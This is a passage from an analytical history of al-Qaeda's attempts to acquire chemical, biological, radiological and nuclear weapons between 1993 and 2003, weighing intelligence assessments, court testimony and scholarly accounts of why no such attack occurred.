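Sufaat did not have the laboratory for long. If he began after the bombings of December 2000, he had at most nine or ten months before the American-led campaign in Afghanistan started on 7 October 2001, and he and Hambali apparently spent part of that time on buying trips abroad. The invasion, which al-Qaeda had provoked by attacking New York and Washington, ended his work there.

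Sufaat fled to Karachi and then, on Hambali's advice, went to Bogor in Indonesia to start again. He approached a relative of Hambali's who worked in the microbiology division of an Indonesian institute, but the relative refused to help. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December 2001, about two months after he had lost the laboratory. Pita and Gunaratna learned of the move and the refusal from interviews with intelligence officers who had helped question Sufaat and Hambali.

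In their view, these failed attempts to recruit scientists with access to collections of microbes were typical of the whole programme. Al-Zawahiri had been right that he needed a specialist, but he never found one who was qualified, willing and trustworthy enough. Rauf would give only limited help, Sufaat lacked the training, and the man in Bogor would not help at all. Counts of incidents do not capture the barrier created when microbiologists refuse to help, which has little to do with how difficult the science is.

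Khalid Sheikh Mohammed told a military tribunal at Guantánamo Bay in 2007 that he had been involved in the biological programme after Atef's death. When Atef died, the laboratory was already gone, and Sufaat was arrested weeks later. Pakistani and American agents captured Mohammed in Rawalpindi in March 2003 in the house of another microbiologist, Abdul Quddoos Khan. Malaysia released Sufaat in November 2008, saying that he had shown remorse after almost seven years of rehabilitation. His release was one of the events that led Pita and Gunaratna to ask whether a third phase could follow. They thought that al-Qaeda would need strong support from an affiliate or a sponsor, and that small independent cells were much less likely to assemble the range of skills needed.

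### What American intelligence missed

American analysts learned most of this after the programme had ended. In March 2005 a commission that President George W. Bush had appointed to review intelligence on weapons of mass destruction published its report. (A separate congressional body, the WMD Commission, later predicted an attack by 2013.) One chapter, *Case Study*, compared what the intelligence agencies had believed about al-Qaeda's weapons in Afghanistan with what the war revealed.

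The Commission found that the agencies had correctly judged that al-Qaeda had little ability to cause mass casualties with these weapons, but that its biological programme was further along than analysts had thought. It described the programme as extensive and well organised, and said that work had gone on for two years before September 2001 at several sites, two of which had commercial equipment and specially trained operators. Al-Qaeda was mostly interested in one agent, but captured documents showed that it had considered others.

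The Commission could not name that main agent in an unclassified report, so it used the label "Agent X". Wesley thinks Agent X is most likely anthrax. Leitenberg is almost certain that it is, and his second guess is botulinum toxin. Botulinum toxin seems unlikely, because the Commission openly names it among the cruder agents al-Qaeda's members had learned about, and then describes Agent X as far more dangerous. The Commission also mentions handwritten notes and scientific articles on Agent X from a training camp, which sound like Rauf's papers. If so, Rauf's search, Sufaat's laboratory and Agent X all concern the same organism.

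An official at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center told the Commission that the agencies had "entirely missed" the size and scope of the Agent X work because they "did not have the data." Without a few key documents from Afghanistan, he said, they might still not have understood it.

The main reason was that nobody had got an informant inside. The Commission accepted that this would always be hard with such a secretive group, but it was more critical of how the analysts worked. Specialists in state weapons programmes had most of the technical knowledge but were used to modern, large-scale production. Terrorism specialists had to think about cruder methods and used different terms for the same weapons. Regional specialists on Afghanistan were concerned with politics, opium and the Taliban. The three groups often did not work together. In 2000 some of the state-programme analysts thought that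 their colleagues in terrorism were overrating the threat, because Afghanistan did not have the resources for a sophisticated programme, but the two sides never properly debated the question. Some of the resulting assessments gave no evidence for their conclusions, and others relied on a single source.

The criticism is fair, but the sceptics were not very wrong. Al-Qaeda's programme was larger than they expected, but it was still a small programme in a poor country and had produced no weapon. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the American forces in Afghanistan, said in February 2002 that his troops had examined more than 110 sites without finding evidence that al-Qaeda had made a chemical or biological weapon. The analysts had missed an organised effort that might have succeeded if it had been left alone for longer. The Commission warned that another intelligence failure could have followed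 if the work had continued.

Leitenberg gives less weight to the phrase "further along". He argues that if the agencies had almost no hard information about the programme before the war, nearly anything they found would have looked more advanced than they had expected. He concedes that the two equipped sites may point to work beyond what the public documents show.

### Did al-Qaeda ever have a dangerous strain?

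Published accounts contradict each other on whether Sufaat had a strain of anthrax that could kill, and how far the programme got depends largely on the answer. If he did, al-Qaeda had passed the stage at which Aum failed, and the invasion interrupted a programme that was making progress. If he did not, al-Qaeda had failed to complete the first stage after two years of work under the personal direction of its second-in-command, and technical difficulty explains more of the outcome.

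Mowatt-Larssen's account is the most confident. The Deccan Herald reported him as saying that al-Qaeda had a laboratory and deadly strains before September 2001, but had apparently not turned the anthrax into a weapon when the invasion forced the scientists to flee.

The Commission was more guarded. It wrote that intelligence reports supported the hypothesis that al-Qaeda had acquired several biological agents, possibly as early as 1999, and had equipment for limited, basic production of Agent X. Other reports indicated that the group had isolated cultures of the agent. The Commission added that questions remained about how extensive the work had been and how reliable these reports were.

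The passage looks even weaker beside the agencies' earlier view. In the assessment that the Commission used to represent pre-war opinion, analysts had already judged that al-Qaeda had "probably" acquired at least a small amount of a virulent strain. That assessment is dated 22 October 2001, two weeks after the bombing of Afghanistan began and at the height of the alarm over the anthrax mailings in the United States. The analysts thought the group probably had the organism before they had seen the laboratories or learned of most of the programme that was supposed to have obtained it. After the war they had the letters, the sites and several prisoners, but the Commission still could not say with confidence that the group had ever held the organism. If the analysts had guessed correctly, this better access would normally have confirmed it.

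Pita and Gunaratna conclude from the letters that Rauf could not get a dangerous strain. They say that a microbiologist like Sufaat might have been able to find one, but note that he had only a bachelor's degree, and they do not claim that al-Qaeda had such a strain. Dass goes a little further and writes that the invasion came before Sufaat could develop a disease-causing strain. His account of the two phases is similar to theirs, so it may not be separate evidence.

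Leitenberg is the most sceptical of them. He thinks the group never obtained a dangerous strain, and that the only one within its reach in Afghanistan was a harmless vaccine strain. He cites reports of Hambali's interrogation, in which Hambali apparently said that Sufaat had been unable to obtain the right kind. This is more useful than most of the testimony because Hambali had recruited Sufaat and helped with the work. Leitenberg also thinks the Commission's passage may add nothing of substance to the papers already made public. When asked whether people should be less sceptical of this intelligence than of the earlier claims about Iraq's biological weapons, which had turned out to be wrong, one of the Commission's own members said no.

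These writers disagree partly because they use different kinds of evidence. Leitenberg uses the released letters and press reports of interrogations. The letters are excellent evidence, but they end before Sufaat arrived, so they cannot show what he did in 2001. Pita and Gunaratna add their own interviews with unnamed intelligence officers, whom other researchers cannot question. The Commission should be the best informed because it had access to classified reports from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, but it could not show readers those reports and did not fully trust them. Mowatt-Larssen had seen much of the secret material in his job, but his published chronology uses public sources and relies heavily on the memoir of Tenet, his former superior at the CIA.

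That chronology contains one specific piece of evidence, a report that Sufaat spent a week in August 2001 briefing al-Zawahiri and Hambali on his reportedly successful efforts to isolate and produce a lethal strain. If the briefing took place as described, it is probably the best reason to think that he had one. But it is evidence only of what Sufaat told his superiors about his own work. Al-Zawahiri had dismissed his predecessor for poor results, and Sufaat was presumably not eager to report more of them. Staff in the much larger Soviet programme had faked their results under similar pressure. Sufaat may also have been honestly mistaken, as some of Aum's members seem to have been about their botulinum toxin. Hambali, who was supposedly at the briefing, later gave his interrogators an account close to the opposite of Sufaat's.

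Prisoners' statements can also be unreliable, because a prisoner may play down what he did or say whatever will make his interrogators stop. Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, another senior al-Qaeda prisoner, told Egyptian interrogators that the group's operatives had received chemical, biological and nuclear training in Baghdad, then retracted the claim in American custody. Hambali may have been trying to protect himself with his denial, although he had already admitted to helping with the programme.

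Physical evidence could settle the matter, as the stored sample from Kameido did for Aum. The closest thing to such evidence for al-Qaeda is a claim by the journalist Ron Suskind, repeated in an opinion piece on Scoop, that extremely virulent anthrax was found in a Kandahar house in the autumn of 2003. Suskind named no source. The Commission, which had access to secret files, reported a year and a half later and still treated the isolation of Agent X as uncertain. It probably would not have done so if the government had a confirmed sample, unless it left the find out of the public version to keep it secret.

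According to press accounts, papers and computer drives in the Rawalpindi house where Mohammed was arrested contained plans for making biological agents and an instruction to buy anthrax bacteria. The instruction suggests that al-Qaeda was still looking for a strain, although it could be an old instruction, or the group may have had a strain in Kandahar and lost it in the retreat.

On this evidence, al-Qaeda probably never had a strain it could have used, although it may have had a small culture in Kandahar in the summer of 2001. Even then, Sufaat would still have had to work on production, preparation and delivery. The Los Angeles Times reported that materials from Afghanistan showed al-Qaeda to be only a few years away from an anthrax weapon. But the group would have needed those years undisturbed, and it had already planned the September 11 attacks, which led to the loss of its base in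 Afghanistan.

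## Al-Qaeda's chemical and radiological efforts, 1993 to 2003

Al-Qaeda found it easier to make poisons than to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax. In October 2001, as the war in Afghanistan began, American analysts were almost certain that the group had already produced small amounts of crude chemical agents. They doubted that it could kill thousands of people with chemicals, and what American troops later found in Afghanistan gave them little reason to change their minds. It is harder to explain why al-Qaeda never used a radiological weapon, since the same analysts thought one was well within its reach. There is no good evidence that the group ever built one.

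### Abu Khabab's camp

Abu Khabab al-Masri, the chemical engineer who ran the Yogurt project, was really called Midhat Mursi al-Sayid Umar. He had belonged to al-Zawahiri's Egyptian group since at least the mid-1980s. Before the invasion he had his own camp at Darunta, a large training complex in eastern Afghanistan. According to FBI documents cited in a 2008 Los Angeles Times profile, he trained hundreds of fighters in explosives, poisons and rudimentary chemical weapons.

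Abu Khabab's education suited his job, as Masami Tsuchiya's had in Aum, but unlike Tsuchiya, he is not known to have produced a working nerve agent. Money probably explains some of the difference. Abu Khabab also spent much of his time teaching, which spreads crude skills but does little to improve the agent. He reportedly complained later that his students had not used what he taught them.

Intelligence officials described Abu Khabab to the Los Angeles Times as a cranky, showboating self-promoter who had a stormy relationship with both bin Laden and al-Zawahiri. In later years he pressed al-Qaeda for money to build a nuclear device. A former CIA officer told the newspaper that Abu Khabab had no chance of building one but could certainly build a good dirty bomb.

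Researchers disagree about how much the leaders cared about his work. Wesley thinks al-Qaeda first wanted a nuclear weapon to deter the United States, then changed strategy and turned to chemical agents because it could use them in attacks. Mowatt-Larssen thinks the leaders had little interest in crude poisons and let individual cells decide whether to use them. Al-Zawahiri set up Yogurt and chose its head, so he had some interest, but its tiny budget fits Mowatt-Larssen's view better.

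### The dogs on the tape

In August 2002 CNN broadcast excerpts from 64 videotapes it had obtained in Afghanistan. CBS News' *Al Qaeda Training Tapes Surface* reports that CNN's correspondent, Nic Robertson, said the network had not paid for them. The Afghans who supplied the tapes said they came from a house that bin Laden and other leaders had used. Some of the footage shows men hurrying out of a room and leaving a dog to die in a poisonous gas. Two more dogs die in later scenes.

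CNN showed the footage to about a dozen specialists, who disagreed about what the gas was, according to the transcript of *Terror or Tape* (2002). David Kay, a former UN weapons inspector in Iraq, was convinced beyond reasonable doubt that it was a nerve agent. John Gilbert, who advised the American government on chemical weapons, thought it behaved like one. Jonathan Tucker of the Monterey Institute thought it was a much cruder poison gas. Frederick Sidell, who had retired from the US Army's chemical defence institute, thought the symptoms fitted neither and said he did not know what it was.

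If Kay was right, al-Qaeda had reached roughly the point Aum reached before its attack in Matsumoto. The other evidence favours Tucker. Ahmed Ressam, who trained with al-Qaeda and later tried to bomb Los Angeles airport, testified in an American court that he had watched an instructor at Darunta kill a dog with the kind of gas Tucker suspected. American analysts also believed al-Qaeda could make that gas, but had only unconfirmed reports that it was looking for anything more advanced. However, Ressam may have seen a different experiment from the one in the film, and nobody has published a chemical analysis from the site where it was filmed.

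The film's maker is also uncertain. Time, whose journalists saw the tapes before the broadcast, said only that the footage, if al-Qaeda had produced it, was the first public visual evidence that the group had tested chemical agents on live animals. Coalition intelligence sources told CNN that the experiment appeared to have taken place at Darunta. The men on the tape have Egyptian accents, and Abu Khabab reportedly preferred working with Egyptians. These details and Ressam's testimony make al-Qaeda the most likely source.

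Gilbert argued that because the men could repeat the test, they must have had a way to make a predictably lethal chemical. That seems fair, but the tape is evidence only that they could make enough of it to kill a dog in a closed room. Kay was certain about the agent but said he could not tell how far the men had got towards a weapon. The film does not show preparation or delivery, the two stages that gave Aum trouble even with a real nerve agent.

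Officials in Washington also reacted differently. One senior official told CNN that the footage was very troubling and that he had previously seen nothing to indicate that al-Qaeda had a chemical capability. But AccessWDUN's *Officials say al-Qaida videotapes give little new information* (2002) reported that a spokesman for the White House's Office of Homeland Security said the videos were consistent with earlier information. He added that no credible information showed the group had succeeded in getting weapons of mass destruction. The spokesman's account is closer to the record, because analysts had credited al-Qaeda with small quantities of crude agents ten months earlier.

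### Why the chemical assessment hardly changed

American officials had earlier made bolder claims about al-Qaeda's chemical weapons. In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum with cruise missiles because it suspected the plant was making a nerve agent for Sudan's government or for al-Qaeda. The evidence for this has been disputed ever since. Harmouch (2026) also quotes officials who believed bin Laden "almost certainly" had access to a nerve agent.

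By October 2001 the analysts were more careful, according to the Commission's *Case Study*. They were almost certain that al-Qaeda had small quantities of toxic chemicals and pesticides, and that it had made small amounts of agents dating from the First World War. Its training manuals showed that members knew about common chemical agents. But the analysts doubted that the group could mount an attack with the advanced agents that might cause thousands of casualties.

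The Commission concluded that the scattered evidence from the war had not substantially altered the earlier assessment. One document described work on a pesticide that had apparently been tested on rabbits and dogs. At a training camp, American teams found laboratory glassware and chemicals, and the CIA thought that samples from the site might contain traces of ingredients for a blister agent, a type of chemical that burns the skin and lungs. There were also reports that al-Qaeda had been trying to make this agent and had considered using it against Americans.

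The assessment held up partly because it was modest. Analysts had already credited al-Qaeda with crude agents in small amounts, so further evidence of these could only confirm their view. They would have had to revise it upwards if searchers had found a stockpile, a production plant or a munition, but none was found. Intelligence agencies had also known more about the chemical work than about the anthrax project, probably because so many people had been involved in it. Al-Zawahiri shared the anthrax project with only a handful of people, while Abu Khabab taught hundreds of recruits, some of whom, like Ressam, ended up in Western custody and talked.

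An assessment can also stay unchanged because little new evidence turned up. The Commission conceded that questions remained about al-Qaeda's past and current chemical programmes, and the war did not prove that al-Qaeda had no advanced agent. But the searches in Afghanistan were extensive and uncovered a biological programme that had largely escaped notice, and large-scale chemical production is usually harder to hide than a small microbiology laboratory.

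Abu Khabab's later career also suggests that al-Qaeda had not lost very much. Pakistan's president announced that an American missile had killed him in January 2006, but the CIA later decided that he was alive. In 2008 Chris Quillen, a former CIA analyst, told the Los Angeles Times that al-Qaeda had rebuilt its weapons programmes in Pakistan to their pre-invasion level. A serving official disagreed and said the new effort was very small. Officials agreed that it mostly involved crude poisons unlikely to cause mass casualties. If Quillen was right, a few people in small compounds had replaced the whole pre-war effort within about five years, while hiding from drones. A drone strike killed Abu Khabab in July 2008.

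The chemical programme got further than the biological one. Al-Qaeda got the materials and produced crude agents, but there is no sign that it could make them in quantity or reliably deliver them to many people. Al-Zawahiri later cancelled one cell's plan to release gas in the New York subway.

### Uranium from Sudan

Al-Qaeda first became interested in radioactive material because it wanted a nuclear bomb. Jamal al-Fadl, a Sudanese member who left the group in 1996 and became an American informant, described its first known attempt to buy some. He testified in New York in February 2001, at the trial of four men accused over the embassy bombings.

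Al-Fadl told the jury that he had met black-market dealers in Sudan in 1993, and that bin Laden was prepared to pay $1.5 million for uranium. He said al-Qaeda was "very serious" about the purchase. The prosecutors, rather than al-Fadl, claimed that bin Laden wanted the uranium for a nuclear weapon, according to the Associated Press report carried by News On 6 (2001). Al-Fadl had seen an inscribed container but not what was inside. He later heard that the material had passed a test in Cyprus, but he took no part in the test.

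*The Bin Laden Trial* (Bergen, 2001) reports that the jury convicted the four defendants on 302 counts, from murder to perjury. The verdicts concerned the embassy bombings and did not establish that al-Qaeda had bought uranium, or that there was any to buy. Al-Fadl's testimony is useful because he gave it under oath and had taken part in the negotiations, but he could not confirm the purchase.

The Middle East Forum's commentary on the transcript nevertheless treats the sale as fact, describing the material as enriched uranium and suggesting that bin Laden still had it. That is very unlikely. Wesley writes that al-Qaeda could not tell weapons-usable uranium from other substances in the 1990s, which would explain why it was easy to swindle. In May 2002, experts from the CIA and the Department of Energy found no credible information that the group had ever obtained fissile material, the kind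 of uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear explosion.

### Mahmood's sketch

In the summer of 2001 bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a nuclear scientist who had run a plutonium reactor in Pakistan. The Pakistani nuclear programme had dismissed him in 1999 over his militant views, Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel. Mahmood had published books that predicted the apocalypse and linked nuclear weapons to sunspots. He and other retired scientists and officers ran a charity, Umma Tameer-e-Nau, which had offices in Kabul.

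Bin Laden told Mahmood that he already had fissile material, and Mahmood drew him a rough sketch of a bomb. Bergen thinks the claim was almost certainly false and that al-Qaeda had very likely bought radioactive waste. According to Wesley, Pakistani scientists, possibly Mahmood and a colleague, told al-Qaeda that its material was useless and that it first needed the right kind of uranium. Mahmood may therefore have contributed mainly by telling bin Laden how far he was from a bomb.

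Pakistan detained Mahmood in October 2001 at American request, and he reportedly described the meeting under questioning, but he never stood trial and no court has tested any of these claims. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, is said to have told the CIA's director that men in caves could not build such weapons. Musharraf later agreed to stop Pakistani scientists from helping al-Qaeda.

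Bin Laden repeated his claim in public that November, when he told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. The CIA responded with a paper in which it said there was a real possibility of the group developing a crude nuclear device. The Commission later criticised the paper for not explaining what evidence it was based on.

CNN found hundreds of documents in an abandoned safe house in Afghanistan and asked three experts to study them. It concluded that al-Qaeda had a serious weapons programme with a heavy emphasis on a nuclear device. But the documents could establish only that al-Qaeda wanted such weapons and had collected material about them. By the spring of 2002, searchers had found no radioactive material suitable for a nuclear or radiological weapon. This does not rule out the purchase of radioactive waste that Bergen described, because the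 waste may have been too weak to be useful or the buyers may have taken it out of the country.

### José Padilla

The best-known radiological plot came after the invasion and never got as far as acquiring materials. In spring 2002 Abu Zubaydah, an al-Qaeda associate in US custody, told interrogators about an American who wanted to set off a dirty bomb in the United States. The FBI identified the man as José Padilla and arrested him at Chicago's main airport in May. A month later the attorney general, John Ashcroft, announced that the government had disrupted an unfolding plot to attack the country with a radioactive bomb.

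Officials never tried to prove that claim in a criminal court. President Bush declared Padilla an enemy combatant, and the military held him without charge for more than three years. When prosecutors charged him, the indictment did not mention the alleged dirty bomb plot that had made him famous. In August 2007 a jury in Miami convicted him of conspiring to murder, kidnap and maim people overseas and of supporting terrorists.

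The Justice Department's account of the plot, published in June 2004, makes it sound less advanced than Ashcroft had suggested. According to the account, Padilla and an accomplice took Abu Zubaydah a plan for a nuclear bomb that they had found on the internet. Abu Zubaydah was sceptical, and the plan changed to a dirty bomb. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed doubted that too and wanted Padilla to blow up apartment buildings instead. Most of this came from prisoners under interrogation, including Padilla, who had no lawyer with him, so it deserves the same caution as Hambali's statements about anthrax. But the government had little obvious reason to invent a story that weakened its original claim.

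If the account is accurate, nobody had acquired any radioactive material, and one of al-Qaeda's most experienced planners preferred conventional explosives when offered a radiological plan.

### The three efforts compared

By 2001, al-Qaeda's spending on these weapons bore little relation to its results. It had offered at least 375 times as much for one shipment of uranium as it budgeted for Yogurt, a project that at least involved poisons the group could make.

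| Effort | Money | People | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $2,000 to $4,000 for Yogurt; other spending unknown | Abu Khabab, some assistants and hundreds of trainees | Late 1990s to 2001 | Small amounts of crude agents; no known way to cause mass casualties |
| Biological | Unknown, but Rauf complained of having very little | Rauf, then Sufaat, with a few helpers | 1999 to 2001 | One or more laboratories; probably no usable strain |
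| Radiological and nuclear | $1.5 million on offer for uranium; no proof of payment | No known radiological team; middlemen and outside scientists | 1993 to 2002, on and off | Documents and a sketch; no suitable material found |

The last row combines the nuclear and radiological efforts because the evidence is not enough to separate them. Al-Qaeda's nuclear specialist, Abdel Aziz al-Masri, was a chemical engineer who had reportedly taught himself the subject. There is no sign of an equivalent person, budget or laboratory for radiological weapons.

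### A weapon within reach that nobody used

The Commission reported that analysts could not decide before the war whether al-Qaeda had radioactive material that it could spread with explosives. They still judged a radiological weapon to be well within the group's capabilities, because radioactive materials were widely available and al-Qaeda's manuals discussed using them for assassinations.

Mowatt-Larssen gives the best-developed explanation of why al-Qaeda did not use such a weapon. He argues that its leaders chose weapons for the effect they wanted, with little regard for how easy they were to get. They wanted the image of a mushroom cloud over an American city, which a dirty bomb would not have given them. After September 11, they also held themselves to a very high standard. A dirty bomb would mainly cause contamination, fear and economic damage, which fits Ackerman and Jacome's argument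 that such attacks would kill too few people to be worth the response they would provoke.

The low expected death toll is probably a large part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason. Al-Qaeda also cared about economic damage, and al-Zawahiri reportedly wanted weapons that could exploit weaknesses in American infrastructure. Contaminating a business district could have suited that aim well.

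Al-Qaeda may have lacked suitable radioactive material. Wesley calls access to such material the only obstacle to a radiological weapon, but then says that al-Qaeda would have had little trouble buying some. The uranium swindles make the second claim doubtful, because a buyer who cannot recognise the right uranium may do no better with other radioactive substances. Such substances are common, but al-Qaeda's men in Kandahar would still have had to get one that was potent enough, move it and survive handling it.

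This weakens the puzzle. The judgement that a radiological attack was "well within" al-Qaeda's capabilities was based on the general availability of radioactive material and a few pages in a manual. Nobody had seen a device, a test or a stock of material. The former CIA officer who thought Abu Khabab could build a good dirty bomb was presumably judging his skill with explosives. Mowatt-Larssen's view that the leaders could easily have carried out small radiological attacks by 2010 has the same weakness, since he gives no example of al-Qaeda having the necessary material.

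Disruption may also have mattered. Harmouch argues that al-Qaeda might have acquired or built a workable nuclear device if the United States had not destroyed its sanctuary and won Pakistan's help. That seems to overestimate al-Qaeda's abilities, given Mahmood's sketch and the missing uranium. The argument is more plausible for a radiological weapon, which needs much less. Wesley suggests that the leaders may have been waiting for a suitable target or for their programmes to improve, and did not expect to lose Afghanistan completely. But al-Qaeda had been looking for nuclear material since 1993, and nothing in the evidence from those eight years suggests that it had a radiological attack ready to carry out.

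Al-Qaeda's nuclear ambitions cannot fully explain why it never used a dirty bomb, because other groups have not used one either, and few of them wanted a nuclear weapon. Dirty bombs are expected to kill few people, and potent radioactive material is hard to get. These drawbacks would discourage almost any group, and they probably explain more of al-Qaeda's record than its ambitions do.

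## Why al-Qaeda did not attack with these weapons: inability, disruption or choice

Al-Qaeda spent about a decade looking for CBR weapons and never successfully used one. Working from START's data, Dass counts 48 incidents between 1990 and 2017 in which the group had some involvement with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Plots were the commonest kind. (He lists the attacks by its Iraqi branch separately, under the Islamic State.)

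Al-Qaeda's record would look much the same whether it could not make the weapons, the authorities kept arresting its people, its leaders held back, or its planners preferred conventional bombs. Evidence of when an effort stopped, who stopped it and what the leaders said to one another in private can help distinguish these explanations.

### Could al-Qaeda have done it?

Dass blames the failure mainly on a lack of technical skill and difficulty getting materials. That fits where the programmes stalled. The nuclear, radiological and probably the anthrax work stalled at acquisition, and the chemical work stalled at large-scale production and delivery.

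The best evidence for inability is that most of these efforts were already in trouble before October 2001, while al-Qaeda still had camps, some money and the Taliban's protection. Bergen made this case in a 2010 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, calling the group's research "strictly an amateur affair". He pointed out that even Aum, which by his account had recruited 300 scientists, never acquired a true weapon of mass destruction. He also said that some al-Qaeda leaders privately knew their programme was amateurish.

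In the Jamestown Foundation's *Three Explanations for al-Qaeda’s Lack of a CBRN Attack* (2007), the former CIA analyst Chris Quillen considered disruption, deterrence and patience, but not inability. He accepted that al-Qaeda still faced technical hurdles to a mass-casualty attack but thought it clearly capable of small, crude ones. Mowatt-Larssen also has "little doubt" that bin Laden could have carried out small attacks by 2010 if he had wanted to.

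That claim is more convincing for crude poisons than for radiological weapons, because Abu Khabab had taught hundreds of recruits about poisons. A trainee would still have had to repeat the work alone in a foreign city, which is harder than watching an instructor do it in a camp. But some of those recruits could probably have carried out a small poisoning, so inability is a poor explanation for why al-Qaeda never did. It is a good explanation for why the group never killed thousands of people with a germ or a gas.

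### What the loss of Afghanistan cost

The invasion deprived al-Qaeda of the laboratory near Kandahar, the camp at Darunta and the safety in which its specialists had worked. Wesley's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy After the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, describes how the group responded by shifting much of its effort from making weapons itself to encouraging sympathisers to get and use their own. These sympathisers would have had even less money and training than Yazid Sufaat.

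Bin Laden's captured files suggest that al-Qaeda's central organisation later lacked the capacity to run a microbiology laboratory. The Intercept (2015) quotes a letter whose writer complained that one operative could not do his work because he lacked materials and weapons, and proposed using household knives and vehicles instead. Bin Laden's general manager described the toll of American drone strikes, one of which killed the group's former third-in-command, Mustafa Abu al-Yazid, in May 2010.

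Arrests also disrupted al-Qaeda's efforts, starting before the war. In 1998 German police arrested Mamdouh Mahmud Salim, whom bin Laden had put in charge of nuclear matters, while he was trying to buy enriched uranium, according to Dass. In 2004 British police arrested Dhiren Barot, who had drawn up fairly detailed plans for a radiological attack but had not acquired any material for it. His plot had got further than José Padilla's, but Quillen thinks neither man was past the early stages of planning.

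Quillen doubts that disruption alone explains the absence of CBR attacks, because the police did not stop al-Qaeda from carrying out devastating conventional attacks throughout the same period. He lists ten countries where these took place, including Indonesia, Turkey, Spain and the United Kingdom.

The invasion of Afghanistan could end al-Qaeda's anthrax work and still leave many bombers at large, because bombings depended less on what al-Qaeda had lost. They mostly needed local cells and people who already knew how to make explosives, and the camps had been training such people for years. The anthrax programme depended on one laboratory and, at any given time, one or two specialists. But the invasion does not explain the lack of attacks with crude poisons, which need no more of a base than bombs do. It also cannot explain why al-Qaeda did not use these weapons in earlier years, including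 the five it had already spent in Afghanistan.

### What the leaders said in public

Al-Qaeda's leaders never publicly renounced these weapons. Harmouch concludes that they saw acquiring them as an obligation, and the phrase most often quoted to support this is bin Laden's "religious duty", from December 1998. Dass calls the statement a fatwa, or religious ruling, but Quillen traces it to an interview with the journalist Jamal Isma'il. Bin Laden objected to the word "charge" for the US accusation that he was seeking weapons of mass destruction, because in his view Muslims had a duty to possess them. He said it would be a sin not to try to get weapons that could prevent "the infidels" from harming Muslims. He was describing a duty to have the weapons to deter an enemy, and did not say that anyone had a duty to use them first.

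In an interview on 8 November 2001, bin Laden claimed to have chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent". He told the journalist, Hamid Mir, that al-Qaeda might use them if America used such weapons first. When Mir asked where the weapons had come from, bin Laden told him to go on to the next question. Afterwards, al-Zawahiri assured Mir that $30 million would buy a portable nuclear bomb from a disgruntled Russian scientist.

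Bergen considers all this psychological warfare, and Wesley points out that neither the nuclear nor the chemical programme was advanced enough to deter anyone. Aimen Dean, a former al-Qaeda member who uses that pseudonym and says he spied for Britain, also believed the nuclear claims were a bluff. The interview is weak evidence of restraint, because a leader with no weapon has good reason to claim that he has one and is choosing not to use it.

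In May 2003 the Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd issued a detailed fatwa permitting the use of weapons of mass destruction against "infidels". His main argument was that America had killed about 10 million Muslims, so Muslims could respond in kind. He added that if fighters had no other way to repel the enemy, they could use the weapons even if doing so killed every unbeliever. According to Quillen, bin Laden had asked for the ruling.

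Wesley's sequel explains why he might have wanted one. After September 11, Muslim critics complained that al-Qaeda had attacked without the warnings, offers of conversion and religious authority they thought Islamic tradition required. Al-Fahd supplied the authority, and other supporters issued what could pass for warnings. An alleged al-Qaeda trainer, Abu Muhammad al-Ablaj, said in 2003 that the group should save such a weapon until it would bring the enemy to his knees. Any religious obstacle had therefore largely gone by the summer of 2003, so religious scruples can't do much to explain why no attack followed.

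### What they said in private

Al-Qaeda's leaders appear to have been more cautious in private. One witness is Mustafa Hamid, who wrote as Abu Walid al-Masri. A Combating Terrorism Center profile describes him as both a leading strategist for al-Qaeda and its fiercest internal critic. Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Afghan-Arabs Part Two* (2005) summarises his account of meetings of the group's ruling council. The "hawks" and the "doves" both wanted the weapons, because they believed that America would retreat only from a strong opponent, but they argued at length over whether to use them. Hamid knew these men well, but as a habitual critic he may have overstated their divisions.

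Dass reports that bin Laden was the more cautious of the two top leaders about using the weapons, and that he worried about how the media and ordinary Muslims would react rather than about morality. A letter he wrote on 26 April 2011, a week before his death, supports this. In the passages quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Bin Laden disapproved of Al Qaeda in Yemen, Iraq, and Somalia*, he was concerned that the Yemeni branch planned to use poison, and he wanted someone to study the likely political and media reaction first. *Letters from Abbottabad*, the Combating Terrorism Center's study of 17 documents from his last hiding place, found that his private letters dwelt on the harm that other jihadists were doing to Muslims.

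These letters are better evidence than the interviews because he was not writing for the public. But he asked for a study and did not forbid the attack. The letter also dates from nearly ten years after the main programmes ended, when being cautious meant giving up very little.

Al-Qaeda may also have held back for fear of retaliation. Quillen suggested that its leaders had come to depend on their refuge in Pakistan's tribal areas and expected a major CBR attack to bring American troops there. Some senior members already thought September 11 had been a mistake. Saif al-Adl, one of the group's most senior operatives, criticised the decision to confront the United States directly, according to MEMRI, a media-monitoring institute. However, any large attack on America would have risked an invasion, so this fear might explain why al-Qaeda attempted so little in the United States but not why it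 would be reluctant to use poison or germs in particular.

### The cancelled attack on New York

Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) contains the one well-known report of al-Qaeda's leaders shelving a weapon that the group might really have used. Time published an excerpt as *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*.

Suskind's source for the cancellation is an informant he calls Ali, who told the CIA about it in late March 2003. Ali said that Yusuf al-Ayeri, who ran al-Qaeda's operations in the Arabian Peninsula, had visited al-Zawahiri that January to tell him about a plan to release poison gas in the New York subway. The attackers had reached the city in the autumn of 2002, studied their targets and were 45 days from acting. Al-Zawahiri called off the attack, al-Ayeri passed on the message and the cell obeyed. Ali did not know why al-Zawahiri had cancelled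 it. When President Bush asked who had come to New York and whether they were still there, the CIA could not tell him.

Some evidence supports the story. Ali's reports over the previous six months had almost always been correct, according to the excerpt in Time. A New York police spokesman said his department had known of the plot and taken precautions, but the FBI would not confirm the details, according to American City & County's *Al-Qaida plot against N.Y. subways uncovered* (2006). In February 2003 the authorities arrested Bassam Bokhowa and several others, who had plans for the weapon on a laptop, on the causeway between Saudi Arabia and Bahrain.

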